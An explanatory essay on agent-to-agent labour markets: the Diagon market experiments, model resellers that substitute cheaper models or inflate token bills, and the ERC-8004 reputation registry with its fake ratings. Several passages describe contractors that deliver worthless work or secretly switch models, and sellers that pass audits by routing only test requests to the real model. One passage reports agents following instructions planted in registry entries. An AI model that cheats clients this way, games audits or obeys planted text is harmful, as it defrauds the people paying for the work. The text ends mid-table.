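As an invented example, suppose a task has a reference cost of 1 cent and a success rate of one half. One unit then pays 10 cents. If the work costs 1 cent per unit and the deliberation costs 36 cents per trade, trading a single unit loses 27 cents, trading four breaks even, and trading ten makes a profit of 54 cents. In an earlier version of *Diagon*, agents went bankrupt without this scaling.

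At least as the earlier version describes it, the contractor does only one task per batch, and the market multiplies the task's execution cost and reward by ten. The client therefore has only one result to judge. If the batch contained ten different results, the client would have to check them all or rely on a sample.

Other experiments give a rough idea of how many tokens deliberation takes. Fradkin and Krishnan ran a small market in which six models bid for 50 software tasks. It used 5.82 million tokens, compared with 4.37 million when GPT-5.2 did everything, partly because several models had to read each task before one of them got it. The market solved 29 tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 24, so the market used only 10% more tokens per solved task. But the bidding may have added nothing, since a rerun of the market solved just 23 tasks, and a single model that assigned the tasks directly, without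 bids, solved 27.

The overhead was far smaller when the jobs were long. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four sizes of the Qwen3 model competed by submitting short plans. The auction added about 669 tokens to a search task and 1,042 to a coding task, less than 1% of the total. Sending easier tasks to smaller models cut overall costs by 35%. However, the agents did not have to settle payments afterwards, a step that adds to the overhead in Diagon.

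A client with many small tasks can therefore save by bundling them or by going directly to a contractor it knows, as in Smith's directed contracts.

### Trading compared with working alone

Liu and colleagues compared the market with a version in which agents do their own tasks and never trade. Their main measure is surplus per completed task: the task's value, adjusted for the quality of the result, minus all computing costs. This surplus was 1.58 times as high with trading as without it.

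Most of this gain probably comes from the skill packages. A lone agent can choose among the same worker models as a contractor, but it has only its own package and can't copy or buy another. Real skill packages are files of instructions, so a client that regularly needed one might do better to buy it once than to keep hiring its owner.

The ratio also leaves out tasks that nobody completed. The earlier version reports 1,957 completed trades over three runs, but 25 agents each posting two new tasks a round would have posted 3,600. Lone agents could also decline tasks, so the ratio of total surpluses might be higher or lower than 1.58.

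Wealth was more equal when agents traded (a Gini coefficient of 0.33) than when they worked alone (0.42). The payment rules may explain part of this. Under the formulas in the earlier version, a client in the market collects the full reward however bad the work is, while a lone agent's reward is proportional to its score. Every agent posts the same number of tasks, so each receives a similar basic income in the market.

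The same rule undermines the earlier version's claim that trading made agents 3.2 times as wealthy. Lone agents averaged a score of 0.46, so paying them in full would have roughly doubled their income. Surplus per completed task is a fairer measure because it adjusts for quality in both cases.

### Clients that misjudge the work

Clients could usually tell good work from complete failures. The earlier version gives a breakdown of payments from its three runs.

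| Benchmark score | Number of trades | Average payment, as share of bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 718 | 59% |
| 1–49% | 78 | 67% |
| 50–99% | 358 | 87% |
| 100% | 803 | 98% |

Clients could have paid half the price every time, but they paid nearly the full price for perfect work. This suggests that they underpaid mostly because they misjudged the work rather than to save money.

Liu and colleagues call work adequate if it scores at least 50%, and underpaid if the contractor gets less than 95% of its bid. Clients underpaid for 14% of adequate work. Some of those deductions may have been fair, since a job that scores 60% has faults. Clients underpaid for only 5% of the work that scored 90% or more, so about two-thirds or more of those underpaid jobs scored below 90%.

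Middling work was harder to judge. When work scored between 30% and 70%, clients underpaid in 41% to 65% of trades, so a contractor could hardly predict whether it would get its full price. Liu and colleagues also cite a correlation of only 0.16 between quality and payment, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because quality varied so little among the jobs measured. According to the earlier version's breakdown, the correlation covers all work that scored below 50%, and 718 of those 796 jobs scored zero.

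Clients also overpaid for worthless work, giving contractors an average of 59% of the bid when the minimum was 50%. Even the guaranteed 50% weakens a contractor's incentive to do the work properly. Suppose a contractor bids $4, and a proper attempt costs it $1 and succeeds 60% of the time. At the average payments in the table, its expected profit is $2.30. If it instead delivers worthless work at no cost, its expected profit is $2.36. Its record would suffer, but that may not deter a contractor that plans to leave the market soon. A smaller guarantee would discourage this but leave honest contractors more exposed to bad clients.

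Better models would judge better, though not perfectly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with 18 models' judgments of whether an agent's work met a specific requirement. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on requirements the work met and on those it didn't, so guessing scores 50%. On coding work, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%, while several small models scored between 70% and 73%. If a job has five requirements and the errors are independent, a judge that is 89.4% accurate gets all five right 57% of the time, and one that is 72% accurate does so 19% of the time.

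The human annotators averaged only 90.5% on coding work when Peng and colleagues compared their labels with the final agreed ones, so some disputes would remain even with a very capable client.

### The client's reputation

Underpayment also depended on the client's model. In the earlier version, clients running on GLM underpaid for 16.7% of adequate work, compared with 2.0% for clients running on GPT. The payment record gives a contractor some idea of what kind of client it is dealing with.

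Each agent is both client and contractor, so A can hire B in one round and work for B in the next. Agents keep a memory between rounds and can look up past trades, which lets them return to partners that treated them well. Liu and colleagues found that many agents formed two-way relationships, although the rules didn't require it.

The strength of this tendency is unclear. For DeepSeek agents in the earlier version, about 65% of trading links had a link in the opposite direction, compared with a stated random baseline of about 8%. That baseline seems too low, because more than 300 of the 600 possible client–contractor pairs among the 25 agents had traded by the end. With that many links, about half would have a counterpart even if agents chose partners at random.

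Agents also developed different roles, with some doing more jobs than they posted and others fewer. Every agent had to post its tasks, so an agent became mainly a client by winning few contracts, and some of this specialisation is therefore unequal success at bidding.

Agents with better payment records ended up richer, with a correlation of 0.438, but fair dealing may not be the cause. A contractor that does good work gets its full price, which improves both its record and its income. In the earlier version, the record combined what an agent paid as a client with what it received as a contractor, so part of the correlation only means that better-paid agents had more money. The underlying model could also affect both records and wealth. DeepSeek agents tended to have better records and more wealth than Claude agents. Claude Haiku costs about thirteen times as much per output token as DeepSeek,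 so Claude agents would probably have been poorer even with equally good records.

To measure the effect of a reputation record, researchers have to assign it at random. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, did this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs where an employer can keep the work and refuse to pay. They created 36 employer accounts and gave each one good ratings, bad ratings or none on Turkopticon, a separate site where workers rate employers. Well-rated employers recruited workers about 50% faster than unrated ones and twice as fast as badly rated ones.

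The ratings also predicted how well jobs paid. In a separate experiment, one assistant picked jobs from employers with different ratings, and another did the work without knowing the ratings. Jobs from well-rated employers paid 40% more per hour, because they took less time and the employers rejected less of the work. When Turkopticon's servers crashed, well-rated employers lost workers if they were little known and gained them if they were well known. If agents behave similarly, client ratings would help honest newcomers most.

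However, Diagon's rules disadvantage newcomers. In the earlier version, an agent without a record has an average payment of zero, while one that always pays the minimum has 50%. An agent therefore gains nothing by taking a new identity to escape a bad record, but an honest newcomer looks worse than the lowest-paying client.

Clients see a contractor's record before deciding what to pay, so the record may also distort how they judge the work. Contractors underpaid for adequate work had slightly worse records than those paid fairly. If clients rely on the record when they are unsure about the work, one unfair deduction makes the next more likely. A platform could test this by hiding the record until the client has set the payment.

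### Revealing which model an agent runs on

Liu and colleagues also changed the rules one at a time. When agents could see each other's model family, trade between families fell, from 86% to 67% of all trades in the earlier version of the paper, and the quality of the work did not improve. If agents picked partners at random, 83% of trades would be between families, so trade within families rose from roughly its chance level to about twice that.

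One reason quality did not improve may be that clients could learn little from the label about which model would do the work. In the earlier version, all the temporary workers were Claude models, whatever model the contractor ran on.

Labels can divide agents even when they carry no information. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into games where the group had to reach a common decision, such as electing a leader. When agents could see family labels, they split along family lines. The average success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and the groups used 55% more tokens. Shuffling the labels so that every agent had a false one produced the same split, as did replacing the family names with colours. Removing the labels eliminated it.

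These games have no prices or payments, and a client that loses money by favouring its own model family might learn not to. Still, together with Diagon's result, the games make a good case for hiding model names unless the client needs them. A client might need them when it hires a second agent to check the first one's work, since the two should run on different models, though the platform could ensure this without showing the names to the agents. A client that pays extra for a particular model also needs some way to confirm that it is getting that model.

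### Honest instructions and faster replacement

Telling agents to be honest did not reliably reduce underpayment. In the earlier version, clients with such instructions withheld payment more often. This makes sense because about 41% of the work in that version scored below 50%, and an honest client should not pay full price for it. An honest client can also underpay by misjudging the work. Agents told to collaborate did worse work, and hostile instructions mainly made agents trade more within their own family.

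Quality fell when Liu and colleagues tripled the rate at which the market replaced poor agents with copies of rich ones. The market normally replaces at most four agents in 24 rounds, but at the tripled rate it can replace twelve, almost half of the population. Each copy has the same skill as its parent, so the market may lose skills it needs. The copies also start without a record.

Wealth is also a poor guide to which agents are worth copying. An agent can get rich because its model is cheap to run or because it underpays its contractors. The earlier version reports that in a longer run of 48 rounds, payment disputes increased in the second half as the agents became more alike.

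### Small models, reused results and compulsory outsourcing

All five models were small or inexpensive, which probably makes Diagon's clients look worse than current clients would be. It also creates an unusual mismatch in the earlier version, where a much weaker model such as GPT-5.4 Nano could judge work that a contractor had produced with Claude Opus. The 14% underpayment rate is therefore best read as the rate for weak judges assessing work that was sometimes strong.

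To save money, some runs reused stored results instead of having workers do each task again. The market looked up the task, the size of the worker model, and whether the contractor's skill matched, then picked a stored result for that combination at random. Agents still made all the decisions about bidding, hiring and payment, but the quality of a contractor's instructions to its worker had no effect on the results. Clients therefore had less to gain from choosing a contractor by its proposal, and a good record was a weaker predictor of how well a contractor would do its next job.

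The ban on agents doing their own tasks matters most when asking whether to outsource at all. Diagon compares a market where agents outsource everything with one where they outsource nothing. A real agent would keep the tasks it does cheaply and well and outsource the rest. This mix might beat both, but the 1.58 ratio doesn't show which tasks an agent should keep.

The rule also protects the market from its own failures, because Diagon's clients can't do the work themselves and so can't walk away as they could from a market for lemons. They can reject every bid, but the unfilled tasks return with higher rewards, so contractors that clients have underpaid keep finding new jobs to bid on. If agents could do their own work, the same errors of judgment might drive away much of the trade.

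## Model resellers: delivering cheaper work than the buyer paid for

In Diagon, the contractor picks the model that does the work, and the client sees only the result. Companies and individuals who resell access to language models make the same choice for real paying customers, and several research teams have tested what those customers get. These resellers, also called relays or gateways, forward each request to a model and return the answer. Unlike autonomous contractors, they don't bid for jobs or plan how to do them. But a reseller charges for one model, pays for whichever model answers, and keeps the difference, so it has the same reason to cut costs as a contractor that promised to use a strong model. A contractor that buys model access from such a reseller may even deliver cheaper work without knowing it.

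### When honesty pays

The invoice contractor charges $2. Suppose the model it advertised costs it $1.50 per job and a cheap one costs $0.15. It earns $0.50 if it keeps its promise and $1.85 if it doesn't, so honesty pays only if

chance of detection × loss on detection > $1.35.

If the contractor would lose only the $2 fee, the client has to detect more than 67.5% of switches. If the contractor would also lose 100 future jobs that each earn $0.50, its total loss is $52, and a 2.6% chance of detection is enough. A seller that takes payment in advance and can reopen under a new name has almost nothing to lose.

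A tenfold difference in cost is realistic. In September 2026, OpenAI charged 20 times as much per token for GPT-6 Sol as for GPT-6 Luna, according to the price list in Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*

### What customers got

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models in countries where the official providers don't. They found 17 by searching the code behind research papers, and 187 papers had used at least one. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four soon closed. Many of these sellers therefore had little reputation to lose.

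The team tested eight models at each of three popular services between September and December 2025. It first used fingerprinting, which asks a model a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. In a trial where the team knew which model was answering, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest sellers, so false alarms would explain about one of the 11.

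Not all 11 look like cost-cutting. Four matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. In two others, a model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but its accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to have done that well, since Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved just 3% of those problems. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the reseller sent different requests to different models. The evidence against one seller of DeepSeek-Reasoner is much stronger, because the answers matched DeepSeek's version without reasoning and accuracy on the mathematics was 39 points lower.

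The largest loss of quality came from a model that passed the fingerprint test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers used the real model but cut its reasoning to save money. The similar results at all three could also come from a shared supplier or software fault. A customer who confirms the model's identity still doesn't know how much computing the seller lets it use.

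Newer audits also found many discrepancies. *KBF* (2026), which tests models with facts at the edge of their knowledge, reports that 7 of 28 seller-model pairs differed from the official version. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked each model 25 questions five times, choosing questions that the official model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They flagged 14 of 36 seller-model pairs. Claude Opus 5 got 41% right at the worst reseller and 100% through the official service.

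Across the three audits, between 25% and 46% of combinations failed. None of the samples was random, and a failure doesn't prove substitution, because instructions added by the reseller can also change the answers. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 correct answers out of 40 after they removed an instruction about refusing questions.

Paying more may reduce the risk of getting a cheaper model, but the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten cheap resellers and two of ten that charged the official price or more, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy, though with only three sellers they could easily have missed one. A low price also doesn't necessarily mean a cheaper model, since some resellers get their access by abusing free trials or using stolen credit cards,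 according to an investigation by Matt Lenhard summarised in Willison (2026).

A reseller that passes one test can still fail a later one. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, they flagged six resellers again, cleared three and flagged two for the first time. One of those two had matched the official Astra in the first round. In the second, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly, which suggests that it was using an older model part of the time.

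### How a seller can pass the tests

Buyers can't reliably identify a model by asking its name, because a hidden instruction can supply the answer, as Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. Comparing its answers with those of the official model works better. However, research from 2025 examined sellers that substitute a smaller model, an older version, or a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely, and Miao and colleagues report that it concluded simple comparisons can fail, because the same model also answers differently under different settings and on different serving software.

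Their own test asks the model to pick from a list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares how often each option comes up. It costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and it was right more than 99% of the time for the four advertised models they examined in detail. But it also flags many honest sellers that have changed the settings. The genuine DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time when the team told it to answer directly or in a particular format.

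A seller could also recognise a test made up of 250 requests to pick a colour or a number, and send only those requests to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2026) introduces a test without such a recognisable pattern, but the tester needs its own copy of the real model, so the test can't be used for closed models such as GPT-6 and Claude.

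Checking an AI contractor is harder still, because the contractor adds its own instructions and tools to the model, and there is no official version of the contractor to compare it with.

Sellers can also use the cheap model for some jobs and the promised model for the rest. Wu and colleagues simulated this by mixing answers from GPT-6 Luna into those from GPT-6 Astra. The table combines their detection rates with the invoice contractor's hypothetical costs, and assumes one detection test per 1,000 jobs.

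| Share of jobs done by the cheap model | Saving per 1,000 jobs | Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $135 | 0% | No loss is enough |
| 25% | $337.50 | 4.0% | About $8,440 |
| 50% | $675 | 77.7% | About $870 |
| 100% | $1,350 | 100% | $1,350 |

A contractor that cheats on a quarter of its jobs saves much less than one that always cheats, but a client would need a far larger threat to deter it. Substitutes are easier to detect when they are less similar to the model the buyer paid for. The test caught every mixture in which 25% of the jobs went to Claude Haiku 4.5 or GLM-4.5-Flash.

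### Too few jobs to tell

A client could ignore the model and simply watch the quality of the work. This takes more jobs than most clients have. Suppose the client wants to know whether one contractor succeeds 90% of the time and another only 80%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, it needs about

7.85 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

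jobs from each. At $0.50 per check, that costs nearly $200 in total. The difference costs the bookkeeping agent $1 a job, since each failure costs it $10, so the test pays for itself only if the agent has about 200 more jobs to hand out.

After 20 jobs, a client agent can't reliably tell a contractor that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time. The first has a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right, and the second has a 21% chance of getting 18 or more right. A drop from 90% to 50% would show up in about 20 jobs from each contractor, so resellers that lower quality only modestly are more likely to go undetected. Smaller drops take more jobs to detect, and clients that pool their results reach 200 jobs sooner, which is a good reason to have shared reputation records.

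### Billing for extra tokens

Most sellers of model access charge by the token, which gives them a second way to cheat. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. If a model produces "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", the seller can report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens instead of two. A seller could advertise a price 20% below its rivals', report 25% more tokens, and still collect as much as they do for the same text.

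The seller might have to show that its model could plausibly have chosen the tokens it reports. Finding the longest plausible way to split the text into tokens is then computationally hard (NP-hard), but the seller can overcharge without finding it. With a simple method, Artola Velasco and colleagues could overcharge for a small Llama model's output by up to 11.2% when the model's word choice was very free, and by 0.28% when it was more restricted.

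Their remedy is to charge by the character. If two divisions of the same text had different prices, the seller would report the dearer one, so the price must depend only on the text. They prove that when the bill is a sum of prices for individual tokens, only charging by character achieves this. To keep its average profit margin, a seller can set

price per character = price per token × average tokens per character.

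A price of $10 per million tokens equals $2.50 per million characters if each character takes a quarter of a token. The seller would lose money on some answers, mostly in languages other than English, where each token covers fewer characters. In tests with the Llama model, the seller still made a profit on 92% to 94% of answers.

A seller that charges by character can still make the model write longer answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tried five ways of doing this, including a hidden instruction to elaborate. Each made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. To detect padding, they asked each service for a longer answer. A normal service then gives a much longer one, but a service that already pads its answers adds little. They flagged 7 of 15 real services, though a seller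 that asks its model for thorough answers in good faith could also be flagged.

Customers can read a padded answer, but with many models they also pay for reasoning they never see. This hidden reasoning can make up over 90% of the tokens, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). That paper proposes estimating the number of hidden tokens from the question and answer, but *Token Inflation* (2026) shows how a dishonest seller can fool this method and two others.

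Input token counts can be wrong too. For one question that the official service counted as 36 tokens, three of the resellers that Wu and colleagues tested reported more than 4,400. The resellers may have added long instructions or inflated the count. At one of the three, account records confirmed that customers paid for the extra tokens. The bill was correct to the cent at the listed price, so a customer who checked only the price would have found nothing wrong.

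When a client switches from paying by the token to paying a fixed fee per job, the contractor no longer gains by padding its work, but it does gain by doing less.

### Hardware, random checks and payment by result

Attested hardware gives the most direct proof of which model did the work. A protected part of the processor runs the model and signs a statement of what it ran, and the client checks the signature. The client then doesn't have to infer the model statistically, and *Token Inflation* concludes that reliable token counts ultimately need attested hardware too. But the seller needs suitable hardware, and the owner of a closed model has to cooperate. Wu and colleagues add that a signature on the answer doesn't verify the bill, and that the resellers they tested didn't offer attestation through their ordinary service. Proof that a contractor used a strong model also doesn't show that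 it used the model well.

Random checks need no cooperation. Suppose the bookkeeping agent checks one job in twenty, which costs 2.5 cents per job, and the contractor pays a penalty for each bad result found. If the promised model fails 5% of the time and the cheap one 50%, honesty pays if

0.05 × (0.50 − 0.05) × penalty > $1.35,

so the penalty has to exceed $60. An honest contractor would then lose 15 cents a job on average to bad luck, which it can afford. If the cheap model fails only 15% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $270. The honest contractor would lose 67.5 cents a job, more than its whole profit, and would have to raise its price or leave.

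A client that pays by result doesn't need to know which model the contractor used. Artola Velasco and colleagues point to work by Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen that proposes paying this way as a remedy for model substitution. In the invoice example, the contractor could agree to cover the full $10 loss from every failure. A cheap model that fails 25% of the time instead of 5% would cost the contractor an extra $2 a job in failures, more than the $1.35 it saves, so the contractor would use the better model.

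If the cheap model fails 15% of the time, the contractor loses only an extra $1, so it switches to that model. The switch does no harm here because the contractor pays for the damage, which is smaller than the saving. Competition should then lead contractors to pass some of the saving on to clients. AI-Work's rule of paying in proportion to quality is a weaker form of this liability, since a contractor can lose no more than its fee.

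Under the guarantee, an honest contractor would expect to pay out 50 cents a job, so it would need to charge $2.50 instead of $2 to earn the same profit. The client would be no worse off, because it would no longer bear those 50 cents itself. But the client would have to check every job, and the contractor would need a deposit large enough to cover its failures. Both sides would also have to agree on what counts as a failure, and Diagon's clients often misjudged middling work.

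## ERC-8004: an open reputation registry and what was recorded in it

A client that hires a contractor only occasionally may never see enough of its work to judge it, but many clients could judge it together if they shared their results. ERC-8004 is a public standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains, databases that many independent computers maintain together, so that anyone can read the records and no single company controls them. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025, and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026.

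Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected everything recorded under ERC-8004 up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. They found about 155,000 ratings. Roughly 92% came from reviewers that appeared to be linked to other reviewers, and hardly any included evidence that the reviewer had hired the agent.

### Three registries

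The identity registry gives each agent a number and a digital token that represents ownership of the agent. The token can link to a registration file with the agent's name, description and service addresses, such as the address of an A2A Agent Card. The link is optional, so an owner can register an agent before it exists.

In the reputation registry, anyone can rate an agent from any blockchain address except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. An address is an account, and one person can create as many as they like for free. A rating consists of a number, up to two tags for what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details such as the task and a proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke their ratings, which marks them as withdrawn but doesn't delete them.

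In the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a contractor that accepted a task also authorised the client to rate it, and only clients authorised this way could leave a rating. The live version does not require this authorisation. The rule would have kept out strangers who wanted to damage a contractor's record, but it would not have stopped a contractor from authorising fake clients, as Ethereum acknowledged in a later draft.

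The validation registry is for checks that don't rely on the client's opinion. A contractor chooses a validator to check a piece of work, and the validator gives it a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the task, with a deposit that it loses if it reports dishonestly, or check a proof from attested hardware. The developers withdrew this registry for rework, and Singh (2026) noted in *What is ERC-8004?* in September that it was still not part of the official release, so the standard went live with only ratings, its weakest kind of evidence.

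Singh also notes that owners can sell their tokens, and the ratings go with them. A contractor can therefore buy a good record, as well as drop a bad one through whitewashing. A client would have to check when the agent last changed owners.

Reading the registry also carries a risk. Tiago Merlini Ferrão, who runs agents registered under the standard, warns that text on a blockchain can contain instructions aimed at the agents that read it, and that the text can't be deleted. Several models in Microsoft's simulated market followed such instructions when they appeared in a business's directory entry.

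### Why there is no official score

ERC-8004 has no official formula for turning ratings into a reputation. According to Singh, people discussing the proposal argued early on that a single number would invite gaming and give too much power to whoever calculated it. Clients also want different things, since one may care about speed and another about accuracy.

The registry has a function that averages an agent's ratings. The client must specify which reviewers to include and can restrict the average to one tag. The designers expected other services to handle harder tasks, such as rating the reviewers.

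Nicholas, the developer of the agent wallet CardZero, described one addition to the basic design in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread. CardZero's version of the registry stores each rating with a code that identifies the published rules used to make it, so a client can select ratings made under rules it has read. The client then knows what a reviewer was supposed to measure, but not whether the reviewer is honest.

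### How an escrow job works

Ratings are meant to follow paid work, and one live market where agents hire each other is the Agent Commerce Protocol, from Virtuals Protocol. Its escrow works much like the ERC-8183 standard described earlier. Suppose the bookkeeping agent hires the invoice contractor there for $2:

1. The client opens a job, which names the contractor, the budget, an expiry date and, if the client wants one, an evaluator.
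2. The client pays $2 through x402. The money goes to an escrow program on the blockchain instead of to the contractor, and the program marks the job as funded.
3. The contractor processes the invoices, and the evaluator may check the result.
4. If the job succeeds, the program pays the contractor $2 minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. If it fails or expires, the client gets a refund.
5. The client can then rate the contractor in ERC-8004 and attach the number of its x402 payment as proof.

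The contractor is now paid only after it has done the work, but someone still has to decide whether the job succeeded. A participant in the *ERC-8004* thread listed other ways to settle this: a group could vote, a third party could repeat the job, or the contractor could supply a hardware proof. The program could also release the money after a set time unless the client objects. This option costs the least because only disputed jobs need a judge, but a client that checks too slowly pays even if the work is bad.

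AgentChain, a project whose developers posted in the same thread, has a more elaborate procedure for disputes. Both sides put up a deposit and then narrow their disagreement down to a single step of the computation, which takes about 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps. The loser forfeits its deposit. This procedure can show whether a program ran correctly, but not whether a table of invoices is right, because a language model can run exactly as specified and still misread a figure.

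The jobs in these markets pay little. ASPERN, a company that tracks agents' finances, had counted 412,718 jobs between agents on Base by October 2026, and about $1.0 million in payments between agents. If both figures cover the same jobs, the average job paid about $2.40, and an evaluator that charged 50 cents would take about a fifth of that.

Escrow programs can also post ratings themselves. Assay Protocol's program posts a score to ERC-8004 after every successful job, so each of its ratings follows a real payment. It posts nothing after a failed job, so a failure affects the record only if it lowers the score posted after the contractor's next success.

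### Registrations without working agents

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Of the 173,473 agents that Xiong and colleagues counted, only about 12,000, or 7%, had both a valid registration file and at least one declared service. Even those services may not work. When ASPERN later contacted 2,579 servers that agents had listed, 683 answered.

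More than half of the agents on Ethereum and 37% of those on Base had no link to a file. Most agents on BSC had valid files, but tens of thousands shared the same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

An empty registration isn't necessarily a sign of fraud, since some platforms register identities in bulk for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot, for example, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to other addresses. Empty registrations do little harm to a client, which can skip any agent without a working service, but they make the total number of registrations useless as a measure of how many agents are for hire.

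The ratings of these agents are harder to explain, because a client could not have found out from the registry what the agents did or how to reach them. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a file when the study ended.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues argue that a client can rely on an average rating only if four things are true:

- the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale;
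- a few reviewers can't move the average wherever they like;
- each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify;
- manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They conclude that the registry, as it stands, meets none of them.

The problem of scale arises because reviewers can rate anything. SATI's guide to agent reputation gives examples of how to enter different measurements: an uptime of 99.77% is stored as 9977 with two decimal places, a response time of 560 milliseconds as 560, and a one-star review as 20. A contractor with one rating of 90 out of 100, one entry of 1 for "reachable" (meaning yes), and one response time of 560 would have a meaningless average of 217.

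Averaging only the ratings with the same tag doesn't solve this, because reviewers can use the same tag with different scales. On Ethereum, some of the 19 ratings tagged "review" were out of 5 and others were out of 100, so the median was 4 and the maximum was 100. A contractor rated 5 out of 5 would look much worse than one rated 60 out of 100.

### Moving an average with one rating

The live registry accepts any number between minus 10³⁸ and plus 10³⁸. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of v changes the average to

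(n × m + v) / (n + 1).

An attacker who wants the average to be t can solve this for v:

v = (n + 1) × t − n × m.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. An attacker could bring that average down to 0 with a single rating of −1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000, and down to 90 with a rating of about −15,300. In the other direction, a contractor with ten ratings that average 60 can reach 95 with one more rating of 445.

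There is little sign that anyone has done this. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found only 20 negative ratings and 764 above 100, of which 730 were revenue figures. A client can also easily protect itself by ignoring nonsensical values.

Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 doesn't solve the problem, however. An attacker then needs

n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

ratings of 100, rounded up, to raise the average from m to t. For the contractor with ten ratings that average 60, reaching 90 takes 30 fake ratings. Most agents have so few ratings that it takes far fewer. The median agent below 90 needed just one to get there, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed no more than five. A long record gives some protection. Pulling the most-rated agent down to 90 would take 171 ratings of 0.

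### Ratings with no job behind them

Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings on each blockchain came without a proof of payment or a reference to a task. Both are optional, so an honest client might have left them out. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked the reviewers on Base and found that only 6.2% had ever paid for anything through the mechanism that x402 uses for payments in USDC, a dollar stablecoin.

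This test misses some real clients. A company may pay from one address and rate from another, which is likely if a custodian holds its money, as a developer in the discussion thread reports. Assay's escrow program also rates from its own address. But such cases would have to be extremely common to explain why 94% of reviewers had no payment history, and the repetitive ratings described below make that unlikely.

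Even a payment proof is weaker evidence than it seems. On Base, 770 ratings included one, and Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of these ratings as coming from linked reviewers, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. They point out that nobody verifies the proofs, so a reviewer could invent one. Most of the proofs seem to be real, though. An x402 payment number was included in 669 of them, and 668 of those could be traced to real payments into the Agent Commerce Protocol's escrow.

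There are two likely explanations. Contractors may have used second identities to hire themselves, which costs only the fees because the rest of the money comes back. Or honest clients may have received their starting funds from the same source, so the method linked them by mistake. The study doesn't establish which is right, and this matters a great deal because a careful client would trust these ratings most.

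### Less than three cents for nine fake ratings

The median fee for recording a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. At the Base fee, the nine fake ratings that pushed the invoice contractor over the bookkeeping agent's threshold would cost 2.4 cents, and they could win the contractor a $2 job. The 30 fake ratings in the example above would cost 8 cents, and the 171 bad ratings against the most-rated agent would cost 46 cents.

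A cheat may also have to put a little money into new addresses, but can use the same address for many ratings. One address on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

Xiong and colleagues compare these fees with what agents earn. Among agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median total received was $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating, and the mean was $16.74. The ratio doesn't mean much, because an agent's past income isn't the same as what a cheat could gain from a better score. But a rating costs so little that even a tiny gain would cover it.

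Incomes were so low that it is unclear why anyone would fake so many ratings. The ratings themselves suggest that many had nothing to do with winning jobs.

### Who wrote the ratings

Every address needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so someone has to send it a first payment. Xiong and colleagues traced these payments to their source and grouped reviewers whose money came from the same address, either directly or through other addresses. They also connected groups across the three blockchains. They treated reviewers in the same group as likely Sybils, meaning identities that one party controls.

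| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
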